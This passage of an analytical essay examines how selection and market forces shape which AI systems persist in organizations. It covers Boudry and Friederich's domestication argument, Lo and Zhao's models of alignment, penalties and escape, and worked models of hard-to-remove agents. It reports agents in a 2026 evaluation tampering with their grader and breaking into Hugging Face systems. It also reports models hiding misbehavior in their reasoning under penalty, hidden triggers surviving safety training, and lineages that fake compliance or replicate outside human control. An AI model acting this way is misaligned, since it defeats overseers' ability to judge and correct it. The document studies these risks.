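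| Source | Commercial interest | What the figures measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Invests in Anthropic | Share of business spending on model access, 2023 to 2026 | 50%, 34%, 27%, 31% | 12%, 24%, 40%, 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Their firm invests in OpenAI | Share of large companies' model spending, January 2026 | About 56% | Not stated |
| SaaStr | Research firm sells the survey data | Share of companies using a provider and planning to continue | 62% (September 2025), 56% (March 2026) | 21% to 48% in a year |
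| Kharazian | Ramp sells cards and spending software | Share of Ramp's business customers paying, October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Langfuse | Sells monitoring software | Share of model use in its records, October 2024 and September 2025 | 82.7%, 55.3% | 6.8%, 7.3% |

Each of the two venture capital firms gives the largest share to the company it has invested in, and their estimates of OpenAI's share, made less than two months apart, differ by almost 30 points. Some of the difference may come from whom they surveyed, since Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Both firms agree that OpenAI's lead shrank between 2023 and early 2026, which counts against the idea that the first provider an office adopts keeps its lead.

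In a growing market, however, rivals can overtake a provider and reduce its share even if no customer removes its system. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI in use grew from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled while its share fell from 21 to 9 percent.

### Replacing a model and replacing a system

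Most of this evidence concerns models and their providers, but much of what makes an AI system hard to remove is in its harness. Two of the apps in Fradkin's study, Cline and Roo Code, are coding harnesses, and their users switched freely between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek within them. Models can therefore be replaced often even if harnesses rarely are.

Some of the evidence on applications supports this. Menlo's 2026 report estimates that companies founded around AI have 96 percent of the market for coding tools. Established vendors have 91 percent of the market for AI in IT departments, 88 percent in data science and 68 percent in human resources, and their share of each has grown since 2025. Tully and colleagues had already observed that established vendors do best where deep integration and existing dependencies matter more than new features. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65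 percent of large companies preferred an established vendor's product when one was available, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems.

Competition seems to replace AI systems fastest where they have few integrations with other software. This may be because integration is useful and buyers are right to value it, or because removal costs keep worse products in place. Market shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

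### How much inefficiency firms survive

Alchian's argument requires only that surviving firms make a profit, and a profitable firm may be far from the best in its industry. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), Chad Syverson reports that within a typical, narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Other researchers found ratios above five to one in China and India.

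These gaps also last. Plants keep about 60 to 80 percent of their advantage or shortfall from one year to the next, so between a fifth and a half of it remains after three years. If a factory can stay open while producing half as much as a competitor from the same materials and labor, an insurer can probably survive an extra $60,000 a year in costs.

Competition does appear to have some effect. Less productive plants close more often, as Alchian would expect. In an earlier study, Syverson compared local markets for ready-mixed concrete, which sets too fast to travel far. Where builders had more plants within reach, fewer very unproductive plants survived. The economic case should therefore hold better for companies whose customers can easily switch to a rival.

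### Organizations that survive by changing little

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection among organizations favors those that resist change. Customers, investors and regulators prefer an organization that does the same thing reliably and can explain how it did it. That takes stable routines, which are hard to alter. A major reorganization eliminates them and exposes the organization to the high risk of failure that new organizations face.

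If Hannan and Freeman are right that selection favors firms that resist change, competition among firms may protect an agent that is hard to remove. An insurer that replaced such an agent might get its accounts wrong for a quarter, just when its auditors and customers were watching, while a competitor that kept its old agent went on paying claims as usual.

Their claim applies mainly to an organization's core, including its mission, lines of authority and basic technology, and they expected less important parts to be easier to change. The claims agent was arguably peripheral in its first month, but it became closer to the core once three departments had built their work around it.

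Later research gives the theory partial support. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied about a thousand Finnish newspapers in *Resetting the Clock* (1993) and found that a major change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of closing, after which the risk declined. An organization that survives a change can therefore still benefit from it. Newspapers also changed much more slowly than AI does. When a rival's costs fall by a fifth in a month, not changing may be riskier than it was for a Finnish newspaper.

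### Releases and bankruptcies

Alchian's argument does not apply to public bodies. A tax office has no competitor to take its taxpayers, so a costly system cannot drive it out of business. The US Internal Revenue Service built its main file of individual taxpayers in the 1960s and still relied on it half a century later. Courts, police forces and benefits agencies have no competitors either. Voters and auditors may force a change, but they act on a much weaker signal than a loss of customers.

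Even private firms fail slowly compared with the pace of AI releases. About 8 percent of US firms with employees close in a typical year, most of them small or young. A firm that faced that risk every year would last about twelve years on average. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and five more leading models by early February 2026, or about one every four months. At that pace, one provider would release about 37 models before the average firm closed.

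Differences in growth between firms, the mechanism Nelson and Winter emphasized, also replace systems slowly. Suppose insurers with newer agents grow by 5 percent a year and those with older agents by 2 percent, and each group starts with half the market. After 24 years, the insurers with older agents still have a third of it.

The speed at which companies adopt new models therefore comes from managers who switch while their firms are doing well, not from bankruptcy or slow growth. Managers face the decision more often when releases are frequent, and lower prices make switching more attractive, but each time they weigh the saving against the cost of removing the present system. The insurer's entangled agent is much more likely to go because a rival system becomes cheap enough to change the finance director's mind than because the insurer fails.

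## The case that people breed AI systems to be controllable

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection produces different results when people make the choices, as when a finance director renews an agent or a developer decides which model to release. They were replying to Hendrycks, who expects competition to produce selfish and power-seeking AI. They compare people who choose AI systems to dog breeders, who tend to get the animals they want. If buyers want AI systems that are easy to control, being hard to remove should count against a system.

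### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. They borrow a finer scheme from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who rates evolving populations on several scales. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly success changes when a trait changes a little, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than accident. Most animals score high on all of them. Computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but most never mutate.

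Developers often redesign large parts of an AI system at once, whereas genes mostly change in small steps. Companies also take ideas from rivals and open models, so a new system may inherit from many older ones that have little to do with each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as these lines of descent become tangled.

The scale for how much an individual's success depends on its own features can also be applied to the insurer's entangled agent, although Boudry and Friederich do not use it this way. The agent is a marginal case because it survives largely through what other departments built around it. Marginal selection can still change the mix of systems. The company ended its cost-cutting drive with seven hard-to-remove agents out of eleven, and that outcome did not require small mutations or clear lines of descent.

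Boudry and Friederich's main point is that people direct both the variation, by designing new versions, and the selection, by deciding which versions survive. Directing selection matters more, because even if new versions arose at random, a selector with a purpose would determine which traits accumulate. Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish purposeful selection from blind selection. They argue that Hendrycks shows that AI evolves in Lewontin's broad sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only if selection is blind. Hendrycks set the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but think the distinction determines which traits we should expect AI systems to have.

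### What breeders select for

Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet many dogs are the opposite of selfish, because breeders have favored meekness and obedience, and people kill aggressive animals or stop them from breeding. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got vicious ones by the same method, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". A weapon that an army selects for killing is also domesticated, as long as the army decides which versions to copy.

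On this view, a species is domesticated if people control its reproduction. People do not control how most house cats breed, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. AI systems count as domesticated by this standard because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

A market could still produce something no buyer wanted, so Boudry and Friederich look at earlier risky technologies. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced standards. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competing operators would cut corners.

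Competition can reward a trait only if buyers can observe it, which weakens the comparison between dependence and plane crashes. Everyone hears about a crash, and passengers can avoid the airline the next day. But no one publishes the cost of removing an AI claims agent, and the insurer itself learns the figure only when it looks into removing the agent.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two ways. It has far more uses, so regulators will find it hard to foresee every failure, and its inner workings are obscure even to its developers. They answer that more uses bring more tests, each of which adds a selection pressure that people control. On obscurity, they point out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes. Breeders sometimes had accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous, but they still directed the selection.

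### Systems that reproduce without supervision

The argument holds only while people control how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect that blind selection would take over if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied. The systems would compete for computing time and money, and those that resisted being switched off would leave more copies. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that return to breeding on their own, and agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous. They add that a very capable AI might plan its own successors, in which case people would no longer control the process, but it would not be blind.

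Boudry has since written that feral AI seems bound to appear at some point, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

How firmly people control AI systems now is a separate question, on which Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation that OpenAI ran in 2026 with roughly 1,200 agents. Much of what the agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went beyond the limits their developer had set, though they were not evolving in the wild.

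### The 2026 exchange

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's April 2026 paper separates breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. Boudry treats this as his own distinction between domestication and going feral under different names. He responded to the paper in an essay, a version of which Quillette published in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in a shorter letter that *PNAS* published in July with a reply from Müller and his co-authors.

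Both sides treat as an ecosystem Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for a computer's memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and a program tests each new version. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this comes closer to an ecosystem, because the agents also improve their ability to improve themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are standard coding problems, so people still decide what counts as success.

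Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open model or an agent template, and many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which versions spread. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way, and that thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without any central plan. He adds that selectors with different tastes make it less likely that AI will converge on one type, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dog.

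When buyers disagree about a trait, such as whether an agent should be terse or chatty, their choices roughly cancel out. But the difficulty of removing an agent pushes every buyer toward keeping it, since none wants the trouble. A thousand independent buyers with different tastes could therefore still end up with agents that are hard to remove.

Another objection is that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for the time users spend with the system, and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry answers that people are still doing the breeding, and compares such products to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. In this view, any harm comes from human aims such as profit, not blind evolution.

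The cigarette example weakens this case where dependence is concerned, because the manufacturer, not its customers, bred the product for its hold on them. A vendor of claims agents could similarly favor designs that customers struggle to leave. Boudry would be right to call this domestication, with the vendor as the breeder, but that would not make the agents any easier for an insurer to remove.

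Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken human control, which breeding animals for milk or fur did not do. Boudry denies that greater ability brings a drive to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond the best human players, and are no harder to control. But they improved without gaining access to anything, whereas an AI claims agent improves partly by gaining access to databases, payments and records. The chess example therefore supports Boudry's view about the desire to dominate, but it is little evidence about whether more capable systems are harder to remove.

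The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that existing models deceive and can retain hidden triggers after safety training, so people selecting systems cannot tell which ones are safe. Boudry argues that models only appear to deceive, a behavior they pick up from human writing, and notes that developers respond by retraining them. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, especially when the system can act on its own.

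Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth's false eyes serve genes whose future depends on fooling birds, whereas a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone. But if developers retrain only the models in which they notice an unwanted trait, then whether the trait lasts from one model to the next does depend on whether developers notice it. The same would be true of an agent whose contract an office renews based on the agent's own reports. Experiments are needed to determine how strong this effect is, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) studies such effects by letting prompts evolve.

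Müller and colleagues also argue that even deliberate breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, and tests of behavior may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says breeders always worked this way until they learned to edit genes. On policy, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying precautions when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry thinks the principle ignores what people lose by doing without a technology, and gives the opposition to nuclear power as an example.

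Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild and disagree mainly about how near that danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable and should examine the whole agentic system, not just the model.

The breeder description fits an ordinary office, where staff install every agent. Whether hard-to-remove systems accumulate there therefore depends on what the staff select for, knowingly or not, rather than on which side is right about feral AI.

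### Docile systems that people cannot drop

Boudry and Friederich's argument is about selfishness and dominance, but an organization can also become dependent on a perfectly docile AI system. The insurer's entangled agent became hard to remove because it kept doing exactly what staff asked. If it had refused to produce the custom formats, the legal department would have had fewer templates to rebuild. Selecting for obedience could therefore make an organization more dependent.

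Breeders also select without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin placed "unconscious selection," in which people favor certain animals or plants with no plan to change the breed, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe how domestication research has moved away from the idea that people domesticated species quickly and on purpose. Many researchers now favor slow, unconscious processes that ran along several lines at once.

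The ears of wild wheat, for example, break apart when ripe and scatter the grain. People who cut ripe wheat collected a larger share of the grain from the few plants whose ears held together, and they sowed some of what they collected. Suppose one plant in a hundred holds its grain, and harvesters collect 90 percent of the grain from those plants and 30 percent from the others. The ratio of holding plants to the rest triples with each harvest, so after five harvests they make up about 71 percent of the crop, even if no one prefers them. The real change took far longer, so the actual advantage must have been much smaller or less steady.

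A budget review, like a harvest, can select for traits that nobody meant to select, even though people control both. The finance director compares savings with costs and isn't trying to keep agents that are hard to remove, but those agents pass the review more often.

Domestication can also leave the breeder dependent. Wheat that holds its grain cannot spread well without people, but the world could not feed its present population without wheat and a few other crops. People depend on wheat even though it has no goals and resists no one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly ask who controlled whom as people bred cannabis for a stronger drug and sugar beet for more sugar. Boudry replies that calling such plants manipulative adds nothing, since human tastes explain the breeding. That is fair, but people still depend on crops like wheat, however one describes the cause.

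Biologists disagree about whether domestication requires human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. Under their definition, National Geographic reports, feral hogs and rampant blackberries still count as domestic. In the same article, the archaeobotanist Amy Bogaard says that people can change their own ways to live better with animals. The insurer's departments did much the same when they rebuilt their work around the agent.

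Dependence is not inevitable. Breeders can select against any trait they notice and care about, and an insurer could require standard formats, rehearse switching its agent off, and reject agents that fail the rehearsal. The domestication argument would then also apply to how hard agents are to remove. But the agent that became entangled was as easy to remove as its rival when the insurer bought it, so the insurer could not yet have selected against entanglement.

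### Lo and Zhao's model of restoration

In their November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao leave out deliberate breeding and ask when selection alone would favor AI behavior that benefits people. The insurer depends on AI systems, but in this model AI systems depend on people to repair them after failures, so a system that people repair more readily has an advantage.

The model's unit is an instance, which is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference AI model. Instances in a lineage inherit the same policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate itself. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c).

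In each generation, with probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared weights or hardware hits every instance in the lineage at once. People then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Their targeting accuracy s runs from 1/2 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A restored instance leaves h_H successors. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds h_A successors for every instance.

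| Average number of successors | Shock (probability p) | Normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

Growth compounds, so bad generations matter more than a simple average suggests. A lineage that grows by half in each of forty generations and then loses every instance ends with none. Over the long run, selection therefore favors the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share f of a lineage's instances is aligned, that average is:

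p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)]

The first part rises with f and the second falls, so alignment works like insurance, with a premium in normal times and a payout after a shock. The share that maximizes growth is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Selection favors no alignment if the formula gives a negative number, and full alignment if the formula gives more than 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the last subtracts the lineage's ability to help itself.

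With shocks in 5 percent of generations, an alignment cost of 10 percent, and no self-restoration, selection under perfect targeting favors a lineage in which half the instances are aligned. That share falls to 38 percent at 90 percent accuracy, 18 percent at 80 percent, and zero at about 74 percent, where people still help aligned instances almost three times as often as self-directed ones.

Lo and Zhao give this minimum accuracy in general form. Selection favors some alignment only if:

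s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Put the other way round, for a given accuracy the lineage's ability to restore itself must stay below a limit relative to people's ability to restore it:

h_A/h_H < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With the same numbers, the limit is about 0.53 even if people choose perfectly which lineages to help. Being aligned gives no advantage to a lineage that can restore itself a little more than half as well as people can.

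People can also reward aligned instances in normal times, such as with more hardware or money. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, selection favors full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90 percent accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10 percent (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. For an office, this suggests that paying more for good service every month works better than relying on repairs after a rare failure.

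Lo and Zhao do not include removal cost, but the same calculation shows how it could interfere. Suppose people judge failed instances with 90 percent accuracy, but some instances are so entangled that their owners must restore them whatever they have done. If 20 percent are entangled, regardless of how they behave, the favored aligned share falls from 38 percent to 8 percent. If more than about 24 percent are entangled, it falls to zero. Owners in this example can still tell good systems from bad ones, but they cannot act on the difference when a system is entangled.

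### How the advantage disappears

A lineage could invest in restoring itself instead of earning help. Each unit of resources spent on alignment adds (2s − 1)h_H/c units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-restoration adds more, selection switches completely to self-restoration, and alignment drops abruptly to zero.

Growth alone can have the same effect. Suppose people have a fixed capacity H to restore failed instances, so that each instance's share shrinks as the number of instances N rises. The limit on self-restoration then becomes a limit on numbers:

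N < (H/h_A) × {(2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)}

Suppose targeting is 98 percent accurate, H is 100 successors, and h_A is 0.5. Selection then favors an aligned share of 23 percent when there are 50 instances, and none when there are 98. Human help is spread over too many instances to matter at the larger size, even though the lineage is no better at restoring itself. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. It is permanent if the lineage can keep growing without people, which requires p log h_A + (1 − p) log m to be above zero. Otherwise shocks keep cutting the population back, and alignment can return.

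People may also stop targeting, because checking which systems deserve help takes time and the benefits of better AI behavior also reach people who never check. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who target become a larger share of the population only if they alone receive part of the benefit and that part outweighs the effort of targeting. If everyone shares the benefit equally, targeting and alignment both die out.

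Targeting may fail even with a sufficient private benefit, because it is worthwhile only when enough others do it too. Suppose people who target are 95 percent accurate and everyone else helps at random, with a 5 percent chance of a shock and a 10 percent alignment cost. About 54 percent of people must then target before selection favors any alignment. Below that, the people who target make a sacrifice and get no benefit from it. Companies face a similar temptation to leave the work to others when one company pays for an audit of an AI system that improves the product for all its competitors, although Lo and Zhao model people, not companies.

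### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also restrict the systems they judge to be self-directed, by withholding computing power or refusing deployment. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty π, the fraction of its successors that an instance loses when people judge it to be self-directed. People misjudge an instance with probability ε. Besides complying, a lineage may put on a display of alignment, at a cost c_D, or replicate outside the channels that people control, at a cost c_E. Both of these avoid the penalty entirely. Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty lies between two limits:

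c/(1 − 2ε + cε) < π < [min(c_D, c_E) − c]/[ε(1 − c)]

When the penalty is below the lower limit, self-directed systems grow faster than compliant ones. Above the upper limit, mistaken penalties slow honest systems so much that systems that pretend to comply or escape grow faster. In Lo and Zhao's example, alignment reduces growth by 10 percent, pretending by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent, and people err 10 percent of the time. Compliant systems then grow fastest for penalties between about 12 and 56 percent. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unpenalized self-directed instance.

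| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Favored type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

The range widens when people judge more accurately. If they erred only 2 percent of the time, its upper limit would exceed 100 percent, so even the harshest penalty would favor compliance. This supports Müller and colleagues' worry about judging systems by outward behavior, since a display can satisfy any such test. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping.

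Penalties work only while people apply them. If people stop, and then help aligned and self-directed systems alike, alignment gives systems no advantage and still reduces their fitness. If that reduction is 5 percent per AI generation, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation.

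Escaped domestic dogs do not turn into wolves at once, and Lo and Zhao find a similar delay in simulated AI lineages. In three simulated cases, the typical lineage mix took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run state. If each generation lasts three months to a year, that is at least 150 years. Lo and Zhao caution that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate and that the model omits the organizations that develop and deploy AI. Managers can drop a system quickly or keep a bad one for years, so within an organization their decisions are likely to matter long before this kind of selection does.

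## A worked model of when hard-to-remove systems spread

What happens to an organization's AI systems depends on how often it drops systems of each type, where the replacements come from, and how often providers retire the models it uses. Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and economists who follow Alchian disagree mainly about how large these rates are. The model below uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the effect of changing the rates one at a time.

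Suppose a company always runs the same large number of AI agents, which all work equally well. Some are easy to remove and others are hard. At each yearly review, the company removes each easy agent with probability e = 0.4 and each hard one with probability h = 0.1, because removing a hard agent is rarely worthwhile. It then fills every vacancy. Let x be the share of its agents that are hard to remove, starting at 10 percent.

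### Replacements from the market

Suppose the company buys every replacement from vendors, and a share q = 0.1 of the agents on sale are hard to remove. No one copies existing agents, so the only selection is by persistence.

At each review, the company drops a share xh of its agents that are hard to remove and a share (1 − x)e that are easy. A fraction q of the replacements are hard. The mix stops changing when the hard agents that arrive match the hard agents that leave:

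xh = q[xh + (1 − x)e]

Rearranging gives:

x/(1 − x) = (q/(1 − q)) × (e/h)

The left side is the number of hard agents for each easy one (the odds). Among agents on sale, the odds are 1 to 9. On average, an easy agent lasts 2.5 reviews and a hard one lasts ten, so the odds in the company become four times the odds on the market, or 4 to 9, and x settles at 30.8 percent.

The share of hard agents therefore triples and then stops rising. The first half of the rise takes about five reviews. At 30.8 percent, each review still favors hard agents, which make up 40 percent of the survivors. But the company then refills almost a third of its positions from a market where only one agent in ten is hard, which returns the share to 30.8 percent.

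Biologists have discussed a similar limit in connection with the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps keep Earth habitable. Earth has no offspring, so natural selection could explain Gaia only if it can work through survival alone. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* describes the biologist Ford Doolittle's proposal that it can, if some individuals acquire changes that help them last. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, reports the same limit that Hodgson and Knudsen described, that subset selection uses up the variety it starts with. The company avoids this limit by buying new agents.

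### Copies of the survivors

Now suppose the company models each new agent on a randomly chosen survivor. Of every 100 hard agents, 90 survive a review, compared with 60 of every 100 easy ones. Copying enlarges both groups in the same proportion, so each review multiplies the odds by:

(1 − h)/(1 − e) = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

After n reviews, the odds are 1.5ⁿ/9. The share of hard agents passes 50 percent at the sixth review and 90 percent at the eleventh, and in the model it keeps rising toward 100 percent.

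| Reviews | Hard-to-remove share, replacements bought | Hard-to-remove share, replacements copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 21.8% | 55.9% |
| 11 | 26.3% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 29.5% | 99.7% |

Selection by copying depends on the ratio of survival rates, while the final share of hard agents under persistence depends on the ratio of drop rates. If the company dropped only 4 percent of easy agents and 1 percent of hard ones at each review, and bought replacements, the share of hard agents would still approach 30.8 percent, though more slowly. With copying, the odds of hard to easy agents would grow by a factor of only 1.03 per review, and hard agents would not pass 50 percent until the 72nd review.

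Most organizations probably both buy and copy. If half the replacements are copies and half come from the market, the hard-to-remove share settles at about 78 percent.

Copies may also lack what made the original hard to remove. Suppose hard agents are still rare and the company buys nothing. Of 100 hard agents, 90 survive a review, and the company makes about 60 copies of them. Hard agents become more common if more than ten of those copies, or one in six, are also hard to remove. If half of the copies are, the share of hard agents settles at 73 percent.

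*Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene* (Jones, Susko and Bielawski, 2022) models a biological case in which copying has the opposite effect. Microbes can pick up genes from other microbes, and a population that carries such a gene for a long time may come to depend on it. The population can lose the gene only during periods when the gene is useless. The chance of losing it in such a period is 100 percent if the population has no dependencies on the gene, 14 percent with ten dependencies and 2 percent with twenty. When the gene enters a new population, that population starts with no dependencies on it.

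Their simulations started with ten dependencies in each population. When the gene had few opportunities to reach new populations, the average rose to about twenty in most runs, because populations that depended less on the gene lost it. In one such run, only two of the original 1,000 gene populations were left. With slightly more opportunities, the gene spread to more than 8,000 populations in one run, and average dependence fell. An AI agent copied to a new office is like the gene in a new population if no department there has built anything around it. Jones and colleagues add that no one has measured how quickly such dependencies form in microbes.

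### Retirement by the provider

Next, suppose that in each period a provider retires each agent's model with a deliberately high probability of 0.8, whether the agent is easy or hard to remove. The company replaces every retired agent with a fresh one from the market. An agent then stays only if it survives both retirement and the review, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for an easy agent and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a hard one. Easy agents therefore leave at a rate of 0.88 and hard ones at 0.82. The ratio e/h falls from 4 to 0.88/0.82, or about 1.07, and the share of hard-to-remove agents in the company settles at 10.7 percent, barely above their share of the market.

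But when a provider retires a model, the company may put the successor into the old harness. Suppose a successor inherits its predecessor's type with probability i, and the company then reviews it as usual. The probability that a position keeps its type through the retirement stage is k = 1 − 0.8(1 − i), and the steady state becomes:

x/(1 − x) = (q/(1 − q)) × [1 − k(1 − e)]/[1 − k(1 − h)]

If successors inherit the type half the time, the hard-to-remove share settles at 13.4 percent. If they inherit it nine times in ten, the share settles at 22.4 percent, and with perfect inheritance it returns to 30.8 percent. When systems are retired this often, persistence therefore matters little unless inheritance is quite reliable.

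With perfect copying, retirement does not change the factor of 1.5. Of 100 hard agents, 20 escape retirement and 18 of those survive the review. Of 100 easy agents, 20 also escape retirement and 12 of those survive the review. Retirement reduces both groups by the same proportion, so the ratio is still 18/12, or 1.5.

This result requires more faithful copying, because retirement leaves so many vacancies. When hard-to-remove agents are rare, 18 of every 100 remain after retirement, and about 132 new agents are copied from them. At least 82 of the new agents (62 percent) must be hard to remove to keep the type from declining. Without retirement, one in six was enough.

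Chance also matters in a small company. If only two of its twenty agents are hard to remove, it has about a 67 percent chance of losing both in the first period, which would leave none to copy. The factor of 1.5 is reliable only when teams copy from a large pool, such as agents used across an industry.

### A cost to the host

A hard-to-remove agent may also slow the growth of the company that keeps it. Suppose that after each period, a company with such agents has a fraction s fewer agents than it would otherwise have had, and that growing companies copy the agents they already run. The factor by which the odds grow becomes:

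1.5 × (1 − s)

Hard-to-remove agents spread only if this factor is above 1, which requires s to be below one third. In general, s must be below (e − h)/(1 − h). If s is 0.2, hard-to-remove agents still pass 50 percent, but at the thirteenth review instead of the sixth. If s is 0.3, they pass it at the 46th review, and if s is 0.4, they decline.

One third is a high limit on s. If insurers with newer agents grow by 5 percent a year and those with older agents by 2 percent, s is only about 0.03, so market selection among firms would barely slow the spread. That conclusion depends on the large gap between e and h. If companies dropped 12 percent of easy agents and 10 percent of hard ones, the limit on s would be about 0.02, and the same difference in growth would make hard agents decline.

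### The Price equation

Selection, imperfect copying and costs to hosts all fit into the Price equation, the formula that Hendrycks cites. George Price, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project before turning to evolution, published it in the early 1970s:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

As before, z is 1 for a hard agent and 0 for an easy one, so its average z̄ is the share of agents that are hard to remove. An agent's fitness, w, is the number of agents it leaves in the next period. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance the selection term and E(w × Δz) the transmission term. The transmission term covers differences between agents and the agents they leave.

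Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the formula by adding and subtracting a single quantity. Let pᵢ be the share of agents of type i before a review, and pᵢ′ the share of later agents that descend from them. Similarly, zᵢ is the trait value of type i, and zᵢ′ is the average value among its descendants. The change in the average trait is:

Σpᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σpᵢzᵢ = Σ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ)zᵢ + Σpᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

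Because pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ/w̄, the first sum on the right is Cov(w, z)/w̄ and the second is E(w × Δz)/w̄. Biologists also apply the covariance to survival within a single generation, as *The ‘algebra of evolution’* does for body mass in a wild bird population.

In the copying case, a hard agent's fitness before the company fills its vacancies is 0.9 and an easy agent's is 0.6. At the first review, mean fitness w̄ is 0.63 and the covariance is 0.027, so the share of hard agents rises by 0.027/0.63, or 4.3 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because copies are perfect. It would be negative if some copies of hard agents were easy. Equal retirement multiplies every agent's fitness by 0.2, and this factor cancels when the covariance is divided by w̄.

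The case in which the company buys replacements is more complicated, because agents from vendors do not descend from any agent in the company. In *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, Duthie and Luque (2025) note that the equation is exact for closed populations, which members enter only by birth and leave only by death. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* extends it to populations with immigration, using the selection term for the agents that survive and a separate term for the newcomers.

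Frank points out that one can assign descendants to ancestors arbitrarily, so the accounting could also treat each new agent as the descendant of the one whose position it fills. Every position then has exactly one descendant, so fitness is always 1 and the covariance is zero. At the first review, hard positions lower the share by a net 0.9 points and easy ones raise it by 3.6. The total rise of 2.7 points counts entirely as transmission, whereas it counts entirely as selection when survivors and newcomers have separate terms.

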